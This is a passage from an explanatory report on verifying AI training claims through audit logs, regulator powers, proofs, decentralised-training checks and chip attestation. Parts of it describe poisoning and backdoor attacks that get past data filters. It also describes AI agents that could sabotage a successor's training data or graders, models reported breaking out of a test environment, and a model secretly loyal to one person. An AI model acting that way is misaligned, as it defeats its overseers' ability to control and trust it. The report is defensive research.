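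Some poisoned data is harder to find. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer. An AI judge failed to pick out its poisoned examples even after researchers told it how the attack worked and which behaviour to look for. In another kind of attack, neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour appears anywhere in the data, and the model infers both from related examples. So data monitoring is useful against clumsy insiders, but a skilled one may get past it.

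A record makes a filter more effective by showing whether anyone got around it. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that if a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned text, an attacker must submit about 287 million poisoned tokens, or around 250,000 documents, for enough to get through. An insider who can add files after the filter needs only 250 documents. The hashes from before and after each stage would expose these additions.

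The record also helps the company recover. Once investigators know which file caused a backdoor, they can trace who added it and which models trained on it, either directly or through another model's output. The company can then resume training from the last checkpoint before the file was used. The key that signed the request points to a suspect, though someone else may have stolen it.

### Who checks the record

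A log deters insiders only if someone other than the engineers who run the training checks it. In many companies this would be a task for internal audit, a department that examines how well the company controls its risks and reports directly to the board. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, note that professional standards give these auditors unrestricted access to the information they need. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also calls for signatories to make the board or a similar body responsible for this kind of assurance.

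Companies typically audit high-risk areas once a year, but the run in the example takes about seven months, so the auditors might arrive after the model's release. Gomez and colleagues describe continuous auditing, in which software performs the checks all the time. Such software could compare the log with the stored files every day and report a mismatch during the run. The auditors would also have to check the software, because an insider might tamper with it.

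Auditors also need to find out how people behave, because two signatures on a job request mean little if engineers share keys or approve requests without reading them. Auditors are more likely to discover this from interviews than from the log. Engineers who recently built the training system should not audit it. Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent chief auditor who brings in outside specialists for difficult questions. The chief auditor can keep the most sensitive material inside the company, and the outsiders make the result more credible.

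### When the suspect is an AI agent

AI agents that write training code or launch jobs can pose the same threats as employees. Delaney and colleagues warn that a model could poison the synthetic data for its successor, corrupt the training code, or tamper with the AI systems that grade the successor's answers. The EU code requires companies to guard against insider threats, including sabotage by models.

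An AI agent is like an administrator who controls the software but can't open the machine, so separate logs and trusted hardware are well suited to containing it. To attack the machine physically, it would have to persuade or trick a person into doing so. Software flaws are a greater danger, because some models are very good at finding them. Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model from general release in April 2026 because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers.

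The two-signature rule also needs adjusting, because two copies of one model may share the same hidden goal, so their approvals should not count as independent. A person should approve the jobs and code that affect a successor's training, and the log should show which agent wrote them. Delaney and colleagues recommend that companies tell regulators how much AI-written code enters their systems without human review, and whether models can extend their own access.

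### When the leadership is the suspect

The position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* lists executives of AI companies among those who might want a model that secretly serves them. It also mentions a released frontier model that regularly consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. A trustworthy training record could help investigators find out whether anyone intended that behaviour, which the behaviour itself does not show.

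Most safeguards inside a company are weaker against its leaders. Banerjee and Aarne point out that executives can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. Requiring two signatures helps little if both signers report to the suspect. An executive can also order an administrator and a technician to cooperate, which removes the separation of roles that protected trusted hardware from physical attack.

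Internal auditors can still take their findings to the board unless the suspect controls it, in which case the company needs outside auditors or a regulator. The company can prepare for this by sending the log's latest hash to an outside organisation every day, which reveals nothing about the data and stops executives from rewriting earlier entries. Executives could still order false entries during the run, and the outside organisation would probably learn of this only if an employee reported it.

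## Training claims made to a domestic regulator

If a company's leaders may have falsified the training record, someone outside the company has to check it. A domestic regulator has legal powers to do this that other outsiders lack. The developer is an identifiable company with an address and revenue, so the regulator can demand its records and fine it if they are false.

### What developers must tell the EU

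*Article 51* of the AI Act sets the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations and lets the European Commission change it as chips and algorithms improve. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed the threshold or will cross it. The notice can be due before training starts, because large runs have to be planned far ahead.

The developer in the running example expects to use 6 × 10^24 operations, so it doesn't have to notify anyone. Its silence is a claim that the model is below the threshold, and the Commission may never see a figure unless it asks for one. That claim can become false later because the threshold applies to cumulative computation. Another 5 × 10^24 operations of training after the release would push the same model over the threshold.

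According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, developers may estimate training compute with an error of up to 30%, either by tracking GPU use or by calculating the operations from the model's architecture. A developer that reports 6 × 10^24 operations could have used 7.8 × 10^24, which is still under the threshold, but one that reports 8 × 10^24 could have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is over. The regulator therefore needs precise evidence only when a reported figure is close to the threshold.

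Developers of general-purpose models must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content they trained on. They write the summary and calculate the number of training operations themselves. Ansari warns that developers could get around a threshold by training on another model's output or by splitting a run across reporting boundaries.

### The AI Office's powers

The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. It has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026, and its powers include restricting a model's access to the market, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

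The Commission can request documents and information under Article 91. Each request must set a deadline and state the fines for false answers. A company may let its lawyers reply, but remains fully responsible for what they write. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation and request access to the model, including its source code.

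Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. The Office has also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other developers' models.

Under *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". The word "incomplete" matters for completeness claims, which neither attestations nor proofs can support alone. If the AI Office asked a developer to list every large training run of the past two years, it couldn't tell from the list whether any were missing. The developer's managers would know, and the developer would risk a fine if they left one out.

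Articles 91 and 92 cover documents, information and access to the model, but do not mention entering a data centre or seizing machines. Authorities would need another legal basis to do either, such as a criminal investigation into fraud.

### Voluntary commitments in the United States

The United States used to have a reporting duty based on computation. Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, covered developers above a set compute threshold and cloud companies whose clusters had a fast network and exceeded 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. President Trump's administration revoked the order in January 2025.

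In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). At the accord's presentation, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

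The companies have agreed that, by 31 December 2026, each will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same date. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

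The controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They concern how models behave, and none of the dated commitments requires evidence about training data or the amount of computation, though an auditor could ask for it. The accord sets no fine, but a company that misled its auditor might face lawsuits or fraud charges under other laws.

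### When a fine deters cheating

Let p be the chance that the regulator catches a false claim, L the developer's loss if it is caught, and g its gain from cheating. Cheating doesn't pay on average if

p × L > g.

L includes any gains that the developer has to give up when caught.

Suppose the developer has a worldwide turnover of €10 billion a year. Article 101 caps the fine at 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which here means €300 million. The developer trained on pirated books and used 2 × 10^25 operations, but claims licensed data and 6 × 10^24 operations. It saves €60 million in licence fees and compliance costs. If the fine is its only loss, cheating stops paying once the chance of detection exceeds

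60 / 300 = 20%.

The fine may be lower than the maximum, because the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the offence, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. If the developer expects to pay only €100 million, the chance of detection needed to deter it rises to 60%. A start-up with a turnover of €100 million would pay at most €15 million, so the fine would not deter it from a fraud worth €60 million even if detection were certain.

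Losing access to the market can cost much more than a fine. If the larger developer earned €2 billion a year in the EU and could not sell there for six months, it would lose €1 billion in revenue on top of the €300 million fine. A 5% chance of detection would then be enough to deter it from making a false claim.

The condition assumes that the people who decide to cheat also bear the loss. An executive may collect a bonus and leave before the company is fined, or may believe that nobody will find out. A company racing to build a far more capable model may also value a few months' lead at more than 3% of its turnover. Scaramuzza and colleagues cite the Volkswagen scandal of 2015. Volkswagen was a named company with a great deal to lose, yet it had programmed its cars' software to behave differently during emissions tests.

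### Why imperfect evidence can be enough

The developer owns the servers and can forge an attestation with under $1,000 of equipment, which weakens it as evidence. The attestation may still be enough for the regulator in the example, which needs only a 20% chance of detection and can get much of that from people and records.

Forging attestations for a whole cluster would probably involve several employees. If five people know about the fraud and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is

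1 − 0.95^5 ≈ 23%.

If a technical check has a separate 10% chance of exposing the fraud, the total chance of exposure rises to about 30%. These percentages are invented, and employees' decisions are not independent. A small group of loyal executives could keep a secret for longer. A confidential reporting channel, a reward for reporting, or protection from dismissal would make each person more likely to report.

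The fraud would also leave physical and financial traces, because a developer can hide the TEE.fail device but not hundreds of extra GPUs. At full speed, 317 H100s perform the declared 6 × 10^24 operations in 219 days. The developer would need about 1,060 to perform 2 × 10^25 in the same time. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the chips alone would use up to 18,000 kilowatt-hours a day instead of 5,300. The developer would have to explain the difference in its purchase records, cloud invoices or electricity bills.

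Cloud companies already collect much of this information for billing, including chip type, hours of use, power draw and network traffic. Ansari considers these records usable today. They don't cover a developer's own data centres, and a provider can't see what a customer rents elsewhere. A regulator that can question every provider in its territory can add up the developer's hours, but may miss any rented abroad.

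Such records usually give only an upper limit on the computation. Suppose the developer is honest and its chips average 40% of their top speed. It needs 475 chip-years for its 6 × 10^24 operations. At full speed, the same chips could have performed 1.5 × 10^25, so the invoices alone don't prove the developer's claim. An attested count from the training program can provide the missing evidence, and the invoices limit how far the developer could have falsified that count.

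Other signals are less precise. Software for recognising AI training from power use, network traffic and chip activity has reached 95% accuracy in cloud data centres, but Ansari found no systematic tests against customers who disguise their work. No published study has measured how often monitoring based on power use alone mistakes other computing for training. Ansari suggests that, in the near term, regulators could use the counters already built into GPUs if the cloud providers cooperate.

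An attestation also makes a false claim more specific. A developer can later reinterpret a vague statement like "We used licensed data", but a signed record commits the developer to one dataset, one program and particular servers. If the record shows that a server was training in May and the maintenance log shows that it was in a repair shop at the time, investigators can question the engineer who signed the job request and compare the answer with emails and stored files.

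The regulator can also use replay, because the developer can hardly refuse to show it everything. Even ten random checks would give the 41% chance of detection calculated earlier, which is more than double the 20% needed here. Before training starts, the regulator has to tell the developer to save checkpoints.

### AI Assurance Levels

Much of this work may fall to private auditors, whose conclusions depend on what the company lets them see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At higher levels, auditors assume less, rely less on information from the company, and examine the whole organisation rather than mostly a particular system.

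| Level | What the auditor relies on | Deception by the company | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely what the company provides | Could mislead the auditor | The best of current practice, recommended as a baseline |
| AAL-2 | More internal information and fewer company statements | Harder, but still possible | Recommended soon for the most advanced companies |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions than at AAL-2 | Harder still, but not ruled out | Not yet feasible |
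| AAL-4 | Evidence strong enough to hold against a deceptive company | The auditor can rule out any that would matter | Not yet feasible |

In the running example, an auditor at AAL-1 might read the developer's training log and check that its figures are consistent. An auditor at AAL-2 might also interview the engineers and compare the log with the developer's GPU allocation records. Attestations would help at this level because they replace some of the developer's statements with signed measurements. They would not bring the audit to AAL-4, because a developer that owns its servers can forge attestations.

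Brundage and colleagues consider the two highest levels infeasible for both technical and organisational reasons, and call for research and pilot projects. Rivals that sign a treaty may need AAL-4. AAL-2 is often enough for a domestic regulator, because a company that deceives its auditor still risks being reported by its own staff, investigated and fined.

An auditor's independence matters as much as its access. Each of the six US companies will hire its own auditor and could look for a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose financial ties and that people observe a waiting period before moving between an auditor and an AI company. They also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US body that oversees the accountants of listed companies, with the power to withdraw accreditation. The published US commitments do not specify an assurance level or what auditors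 may see.

### Reasons to want a proof anyway

The case for relying on legal powers assumes that the regulator is competent, honest and able to keep secrets. Supporters of zero-knowledge proofs can dispute each of these assumptions.

A regulator that collects weights, code and data from several rival developers becomes an obvious target for spies and thieves. A proof would let it check a claim without holding any of this material. One simpler way to reduce the risk, suggested by Brundage and colleagues, is for part of an audit team to read the most sensitive material at the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. The regulator would then have no copy to lose, although an inspector could still remember what they saw or take a bribe.

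Regulators also lack staff. According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people just before enforcement began. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post, according to the Chinese news outlet Yicai. A small office that learns of incidents this way may be unlikely to catch a false training claim.

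A computer can check a proof in seconds, so proofs could save inspectors a lot of time. But experts would first have to review the exact statement being proved and the proof software, and 36 people could not do that for every developer's custom training code. They would need a standard format shared by many developers. The office would still need investigators to look for undeclared runs.

Regulatory capture is a bigger worry. A government may protect a national champion, and officials may be lenient with a company they hope to work for. If the regulator issues a favourable report based on secret documents, the public can't tell whether the inspectors were thorough. If the developer published a proof, a university or a rights holders' group could check it without the regulator's permission. A captured regulator could still weaken the system by never demanding a proof, or by accepting a statement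 that leaves out the starting weights, though the public could at least see that omission because the statement being proved is public.

Proofs also help when a regulator needs to convince others. The AI Office may be unable to send a developer's training data to a foreign regulator, and the foreign regulator may not want to take the Office's word. The Office could instead send a proof that doesn't expose the data. Audit reports solve part of this problem, since auditors can publish a summary and give the full version to boards and some regulators, but readers of the summary still have to trust the auditor.

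These arguments are strongest for a few narrow claims that many people care about, such as whether a committed dataset contains a certain group of books. For a claim about a whole training run, the regulator's secrecy problem has to be weighed against a proof that may take a thousand times as much computation as the training.

### What zero-knowledge audits have demonstrated

Scaramuzza and colleagues designed ZKMLOps, a system for zero-knowledge audits, with the AI Act in mind. They want to resolve the conflict between laws that demand transparency and companies that need to protect their models and data. ZKMLOps organises the work around a proof:

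1. The company's software architect and engineer write down the purpose of the audit, the stage it concerns and the item to check. The stages are data preparation, training and testing, answering requests, and monitoring in use.
2. They choose a proof system that suits the model. Scaramuzza and colleagues prefer systems that produce a short proof anyone can check later, need no secret setup and would withstand a quantum computer.
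3. The software stores the necessary files, runs the programs that create the proof and keeps track of each step.
4. The auditor checks the proof and decides whether the proven fact satisfies the law.

In one example, an auditor examines a model that assesses financial risk. A proof can show that an approved model produced a given result from approved data, but not that the model complies with the AI Act, which remains a legal judgement.

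Scaramuzza and colleagues tested ZKMLOps with two proof systems, using models for tabular data and versions of MobileNet-v2, a small image-recognition network. They found that managing the audit added a stable amount of time, which became negligible as the proofs grew larger. This shows that a company could fit proofs into its normal engineering process, but it provides little evidence about a frontier developer's main difficulty, which is the computation needed for the proof itself.

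They also compared full zero-knowledge proofs with cheaper methods and concluded that full proofs make the most sense for audits on demand, when an auditor occasionally asks about a particular result. For a constant stream of results, they discuss a system called IMMACULATE, which proves only a random sample. If it samples 1% of a model's answers and the provider secretly uses a cheaper model for 300 of them, the chance of catching at least one is

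1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%.

Sampling suits a regulator that can impose fines, because it doesn't have to catch every false answer. Sampling could in principle also reduce the compute needed to prove training. The developer would commit to its dataset, the order of its batches and every checkpoint. The regulator would then choose 1,000 of the run's million steps at random for the developer to prove. If each proof takes a thousand times as much compute as the step, the proofs together would take about as much as the training.

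Such a sample would almost certainly expose a developer that used pirated text in 1% of its steps. If only 100 steps used it, the chance of detection would fall to about 10%, too low for the fine alone to deter the €60 million fraud. The developer would also have to store or recreate a million checkpoints. None of the proof systems described above has proved a full training step for a model with 100 billion weights, so this check is still hypothetical.

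Replaying the same 1,000 steps would take a thousandth of the original computation and, if the training software is repeatable, would catch the same cheating as a sampled proof. The regulator would have to see the batches and the weights, which it can do at the developer's premises. A sampled proof takes much more computation, so it is worthwhile only if the regulator must not see the batches and weights, or if the result has to convince people who don't trust the regulator.

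## Paying strangers to train a model

In a decentralised training network, independent owners of machines, which may be in rented racks or at home, are paid to train a model together over the internet. Payments usually go through a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain and that lets people open accounts without giving a name. *Bittensor Protocol* (2025), a study of the largest of these AI projects by market value at the time, quotes a statement in the project's white paper that participants "can exist globally and anonymously". A customer may therefore know only the machine owners' account numbers, whereas a regulator dealing with a developer can question its staff and fine the company.

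Such networks can train fairly large models. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 72 billion weights that at least 70 participants on Bittensor trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, the training took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, or 8% of the running example's total. Each participant was expected to have at least eight B200 GPUs, which is far more computing power than a home computer has.

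Each machine owner is a prover who claims, roughly, "I ran these training steps on this data". The customer or the network is the verifier. If the customer later tells a regulator that the model was trained only on licensed text, the truth of that claim depends on what every machine owner did.

### How to get paid without doing the work

An owner's profit is the payment minus the cost of computing, so the easiest way to earn more is to skip training steps. An owner can also do cheaper work than agreed, such as training on less data.

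Copying takes even less effort. Participants usually share their updates, the weight changes they propose after each round of training. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues warn in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025) that someone can download another participant's update and submit it before the round closes. One person can also register several accounts and upload the same update from each.

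Owners can also collude. In Bittensor's original design, participants rated one another's models, and *PoGO* (2025) points out that a group could inflate its own members' scores. A saboteur may not care about the payment, and may do most of the work honestly in order to plant a backdoor.

### The suspect owns the machine

Trusted hardware by itself is a poor defence here. The machine's owner has everything needed to extract a key with the TEE.fail method. An owner who works alone has no colleagues who might report the fraud, and no inspector knows where the machine is.

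If a network pays $2 per attested GPU-hour, someone who forges attestations for eight nonexistent GPUs collects $384 a day and recovers the $1,000 cost of the equipment within three days. If the network discovers the fraud, it can block the stolen key, but the attacker can buy another second-hand processor and return under a new name. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* concludes that trusted hardware suits only settings where the verifier has some reason to trust the operator.

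A cryptographic proof fits the threat much better because it doesn't depend on who owns the machine, but it is expensive to produce. Xia and colleagues estimated a thousandfold overhead for LoRA fine-tuning, and *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) puts the overhead for machine learning in general at ten thousandfold or more. At those rates, proving a job that needs $1,000 of GPU time would cost $1 million to $10 million or more. For $3,000, the customer could have three strangers do the same job and compare their results.

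### Refereed delegation

When trainers return different results, a majority vote works only if most of them are honest. Refereed delegation, which Canetti, Riva and Rothblum proposed for ordinary programs, needs only one honest trainer. A referee with a modest computer finds the point where the trainers' computations diverged and checks only that step.

Arun and colleagues, most of whom worked at the company Gensyn, adapted the idea to machine learning in a system called Verde. Suppose two strangers, A and B, each train the same model for a million steps:

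1. The customer fixes the starting weights, the data and its order, the settings and the random seed. A and B both train the model and save a checkpoint every 10,000 steps.
2. Each sends the referee a hash of the final checkpoint. If the hashes match, the customer accepts the result.
3. If they differ, A and B send the hashes of all 100 checkpoints. The referee finds the first mismatch, say at step 350,000. The trainers still agreed at step 340,000.
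4. A and B rerun those 10,000 steps and hash their state every 100 steps. They then rerun the 100 steps that contain the first new mismatch and hash every step. The referee now knows the first step on which they disagree.
5. For that step, A and B list every operation, such as a matrix multiplication, in a fixed order with hashes of its inputs and outputs. Each list has to match the checkpoint hash that the trainer sent earlier, so neither can change its story. The referee finds the first entry that differs.
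6. If the two entries describe different operations, the referee consults the customer's specification. If the inputs differ, it asks for a Merkle proof that the input came from the state both had agreed on. If only the outputs differ, it performs that one operation itself and rejects whoever got it wrong.

In this example, each trainer repeats 10,100 steps, about 1% of the run. Storing 100 checkpoints of a model with 8 billion weights takes a few terabytes. The referee needs only about a hundredth of the compute needed to run the model, so the customer can act as referee.

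That is still too much for a blockchain to do by itself. Designers of many networks would like a smart contract, a program that every computer on the blockchain runs, to settle disputes and move the money. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes Verde as unsuitable for this without changes, because a single operation can be a large matrix multiplication. Arun and colleagues add that Ethereum's contracts have no built-in floating-point arithmetic.

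Verde guarantees the right result if at least one trainer is honest. If both trainers submit the same false result, there is no dispute and the customer accepts it. If they submit different false results, the referee exposes one as false and accepts the other.

Anonymity weakens this assumption, because A and B may be the same person. The network can choose trainers at random, but someone who controls 20% of the accounts will still get both places in about 4% of jobs. That person can cheat only on those jobs and work honestly on the rest, with no risk of a dispute. Using three trainers per job lowers the figure to 0.8%, but the customer then pays for the work three times. The customer can also repeat a few jobs on its own machine, which gives the cheat some risk of being caught.

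Verde doesn't keep the model secret either. Both trainers need the weights and the data, and the referee can access the starting weights and the data.

### Making honest results match

Because of rounding differences between GPUs, Verde's referee could wrongly rule against an honest trainer whose GPU differs from the referee's. Arun and colleagues therefore wrote RepOps, a library that fixes the order of additions. The software for OPEN-1B also fixes the order.

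RepOps made training a model with about 1 billion weights take 67% longer on an A100 and 374% longer on a T4, an older and smaller GPU. Two trainers using RepOps would therefore need about 2 × 1.67 = 3.3 times as much GPU time on A100s as one trainer with ordinary software, and about 9.5 times as much on T4s. Even the higher figure is tiny compared with the computation needed for a proof. However, this version of RepOps worked only on a single GPU with 32-bit numbers, whereas developers train large models on many GPUs and mostly with 16-bit numbers.

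A method by Srivastava, Arora and Boneh calculates with extra precision and then rounds. The trainer records how it rounded values that could have rounded up or down, so that a checker can round them the same way. According to Arun and colleagues, this slows training by 20 to 40% and produces 18 MB of records per step for a model with 1.5 billion weights. A million steps would produce 18 terabytes. The method assumes that hardware differences never exceed the extra precision.

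Another approach tolerates small differences but sets a separate limit for each operation. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes TAO, which combines theoretical limits on rounding error with differences measured on approved hardware. If someone challenges a result, the two sides narrow the dispute to one operation, as in Verde. That operation is then checked against the theoretical limits, or a committee repeats it and compares the result with the measured differences. The customer has to trust the committee and assume that nobody can do serious harm within the limits. TAO was built around running finished models, and which method suits training best is still an open question, according to the survey.

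### Deposits

Catching a cheat achieves little if the cheat can open another account. Many networks therefore ask participants for a deposit, which they forfeit if someone proves they cheated. Some designs accept a result provisionally and give others a limited time to challenge it. This works only if at least one honest person has the data, repeats the work and challenges a wrong result. Checking a job can take as much computation as doing it, so if cheating is rare, nobody will keep checking unless the network pays for it. Arun and colleagues leave the design of such payments to future work.

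The condition that deters a company from lying to its regulator, p × L > g, also applies to strangers. But L, the cheat's loss, can't exceed the deposit, because the network has no other way to punish someone it can't identify. Suppose an owner receives $1,000 for a job that costs $800 to compute, so a fake result saves $800. If the network rechecks one job in ten and recognises every fake, the deposit D must satisfy

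0.1 × D > 800, so D > $8,000.

If the network rechecks only one job in a hundred, the deposit has to exceed $80,000. Few people with a spare GPU would risk that much for a $1,000 job. The network can lower the deposit slightly by withholding payment until the check is over. A cheat who is caught then loses the $1,000 payment as well, so a deposit of just over $7,000 is enough if the network rechecks one job in ten.

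These figures assume that a cheat loses the whole deposit. *Trustless Federated Learning at Edge-Scale* (2025) proposes a similar market that would take 30% of the deposit for an invalid proof that contributions were added up correctly, 20% for favouring certain contributors and 10% for failing to finish a round. If the owner in the example could lose only 30%, the deposit would have to be about $26,700.

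The network also has to check promptly. Suppose the owner fakes 20 jobs, saving $16,000, and withdraws the payments before any checks take place. If the network rechecks one job in ten, the owner has an 88% chance of losing the $8,000 deposit, an average loss of only about $7,000. The deposit therefore has to cover all the jobs that the network has paid for but may still recheck.

Deposits don't deter a saboteur whose reward comes from elsewhere. If a backdoor in the finished model is worth $1 million to a criminal group, the group will accept losing an $8,000 deposit.

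### What live networks check

The live Bittensor runs that Lidin and colleagues describe used Gauntlet, a system that pays for updates that improve the model. The runs didn't rely on attestations, cryptographic proofs or replay.

Gauntlet relies on validators, participants who hold a copy of the model and the training data. To test an owner's update, a validator applies it to a copy of the model and measures how much the loss on some text drops. A bigger drop means a better update. Validators can test only a few updates per round, so they keep a running rating for each owner, similar to a chess rating.

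Gauntlet assigns each owner different data in every round to discourage copying. Honest training should lower the loss more on the owner's assigned data than on other text. If the loss falls by 0.003 on the assigned data and by 0.002 on random text, for example, the difference counts in the owner's favour. A copied update has no such advantage on the copier's assigned data, so the copier's score stays close to zero over many rounds.

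The payment formula also discourages people from splitting their machines among many accounts, because it squares the scores. If ten GPUs behind one account earn a score of 10, that account's share is proportional to 100. If the same GPUs were split among ten accounts with a score of 1 each, their combined share would be proportional to only 10.

Lidin and colleagues first used Gauntlet to train a model with 1.2 billion weights. The run lasted 20,000 rounds, paid participants in real cryptocurrency and combined the updates of the 15 top-scoring participants in each round. In the much larger Covenant-72B run, an average of 24.4 participants submitted updates per round and 16.9 had theirs accepted. The network accepted at most 20 updates per round and also rejected faulty or poor ones, so the gap doesn't measure fraud.

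Gauntlet gives the customer evidence for a kind of outcome claim, that an update lowers the loss, but little evidence for a provenance claim. Owners may use extra data or change the settings, and Lidin and colleagues see this freedom as an advantage because it rewards better methods. But a customer can't use Gauntlet's scores to show that the model learned only from licensed text, because an owner could add pirated books to the assigned data and might even earn more.

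A backdoor could also get through in an update that lowers the loss on ordinary text. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that Gauntlet may miss some malicious behaviour, and that one harmful update can get in before its owner's score drops. Gauntlet limits the damage by scaling updates so that no single owner can dominate a round.

The validators also have to be honest. They put down deposits and risk penalties, and Bittensor combines the scores of several validators. But in the 1.2-billion-weight run, a single validator, the one with the largest deposit, supplied the official checkpoints and the list of owners whose updates counted.

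Loss tests are harder to apply when each machine holds only part of the model. In Bittensor's subnet 9, every participant originally had to train an entire model, and the winner took the whole reward, which encouraged people to keep good models to themselves. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025) describes the replacement, which splits the model's layers among machines and pays each owner according to measured work. *SENTINEL* (2026) presents a way to check such machines. In experiments with malicious workers, the method reached F1 scores above 90%. An F1 score falls when a system misses attackers or accuses honest workers. The method is designed to catch the attacks that would disrupt training most, so it may miss a subtle backdoor.

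Other projects avoided much of the problem by accepting only approved participants. Lidin and colleagues note that INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion weights, and Psyche Consilience, with 40 billion, restricted participation this way.

Gensyn, where Verde originated, has moved away from training. Its *RL Swarm* let anyone with a laptop or cloud GPU help train small models on a test network. AAP's *Gensyn Launches $AI Token Sale on Sonar*, a December 2025 company press release, reported more than 2 million trained models and 165,000 users. By November 2026, Gensyn's documentation listed RL Swarm as an archived product and stated, "No official swarms are running at this time."

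Gensyn now uses exact replay mainly to check finished models. In August 2025, it launched Judge, a system built on Verde for evaluating models' answers. Its newer software, REE, issues a receipt for each answer, and anyone with supported hardware can rerun the model to check it. *Introducing REE* suggests using the software to compare test scores, check outside providers and settle prediction markets. Replaying one answer takes far less computation than replaying a training run.

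### When the provider has a name

A customer who deals with a known company can use a lighter check. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, a system designed for a client that pays a cloud provider to fine-tune the provider's secret model on the client's data. The client never receives the weights, so it can't repeat the work, and the provider would not give the model to rival trainers for comparison.

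AFTUNE divides the run into blocks, each covering, for example, four of the model's layers for eight training steps. During training, the provider saves the numbers that enter and leave each block and sends hashes of them to the client. After training, the client picks blocks at random. A protected program on the provider's CPU reruns each chosen block and compares the result with the saved numbers, and the client learns only whether they match. The provider can train on any type of chip, because only the rerun needs trusted hardware.

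Recording the hashes and saved numbers made training 11 to 28% slower for a model with 14 billion weights and 18 to 36% slower for one with 8 billion. Larger blocks slowed training less but took longer to check. For the larger model, checking one block took between 30 seconds and two minutes.

Jin and colleagues calculated the chance of catching various kinds of cheating with the 8-billion-weight model:

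| What the provider does | Blocks the client checks | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skips 25% of the steps | 5%, at random | 87% |
| Poisons 10% of the training examples | 20%, at random | 36% |
| Poisons 10% of the training examples | 10%, all among those that read the data | 98% |
| Alters 10% of the weights at one step | 50%, at random | 50% |

A lazy provider is therefore easy to catch, but one that makes a single targeted change has a good chance of going undetected. The client does best to check the blocks where the attack it fears would leave traces. It should also wait until training is over, because a provider that sees early checks may guess which blocks it can safely alter.

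AFTUNE accepts small rounding differences between the provider's chips and the CPU. In the training attacks that Jin and colleagues tried, corrupting the model took changes far larger than these differences. But when they checked the finished model's answers in a common 16-bit format, harmful changes could be small enough to pass as rounding errors, so they recommend at least 32-bit numbers for those checks. Their tests don't rule out that an attacker could corrupt the model by making a tiny change in every block.

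The scheme also assumes that nobody has broken the trusted hardware, even though the provider owns it, just as a stranger would. But the provider has more to lose than a stranger. Suppose it saves $300 by skipping a quarter of the steps, and the client brings in $50,000 a year. Even a 1% chance of losing that client costs the provider $500 on average, which is more than it saves. An anonymous owner with no deposit could make the same $300 and risk only an account name.

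## States that can alter or make their own AI chips

Suppose a state laboratory trains the model in the running example and tells a rival government that it used less than 10^25 operations. The rival can't fine the laboratory, summon its staff or keep a deposit. A state may also be able to alter its chips or make its own, while companies and anonymous machine owners have to use chips as manufactured.

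A laboratory attack compromises only one chip, and extracting each key is slow. But even if the verifier registers a key for every server, forty keys are enough to fake the example's cluster, and a state can afford forty extractions.

A state that interferes before the chips leave the factory can alter many at once, because a change to the design, or to the masks used to project the circuit pattern onto silicon, appears in every chip made from them. If the chipmaker cooperates, the state may not have to change any chips.

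### Pressure on the manufacturer

The manufacturer's root key certifies all the attestation keys below it. A government could order the manufacturer to certify a new key that belongs to no chip, then use that key to sign any claim it liked on an ordinary computer. The signature and certificates would pass the verifier's checks, and an inspector who examined the laboratory's real chips would find nothing wrong with them.

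A company can make it harder for a government to obtain extra certificates by dividing control of the root key among staff in several countries, or by publishing every certificate so that outsiders can spot unexpected ones. But a government that can compel the company to sign may also be able to compel it to keep quiet, and outsiders can recognise an extra certificate only if they know how many chips exist.

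Governments already suspect one another of similar interference. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) mentions speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American cryptographic standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. A government that believes this has little reason to trust an American company's assurances about a key.

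How much an attestation is worth between two states therefore depends on which government has power over the chipmaker.

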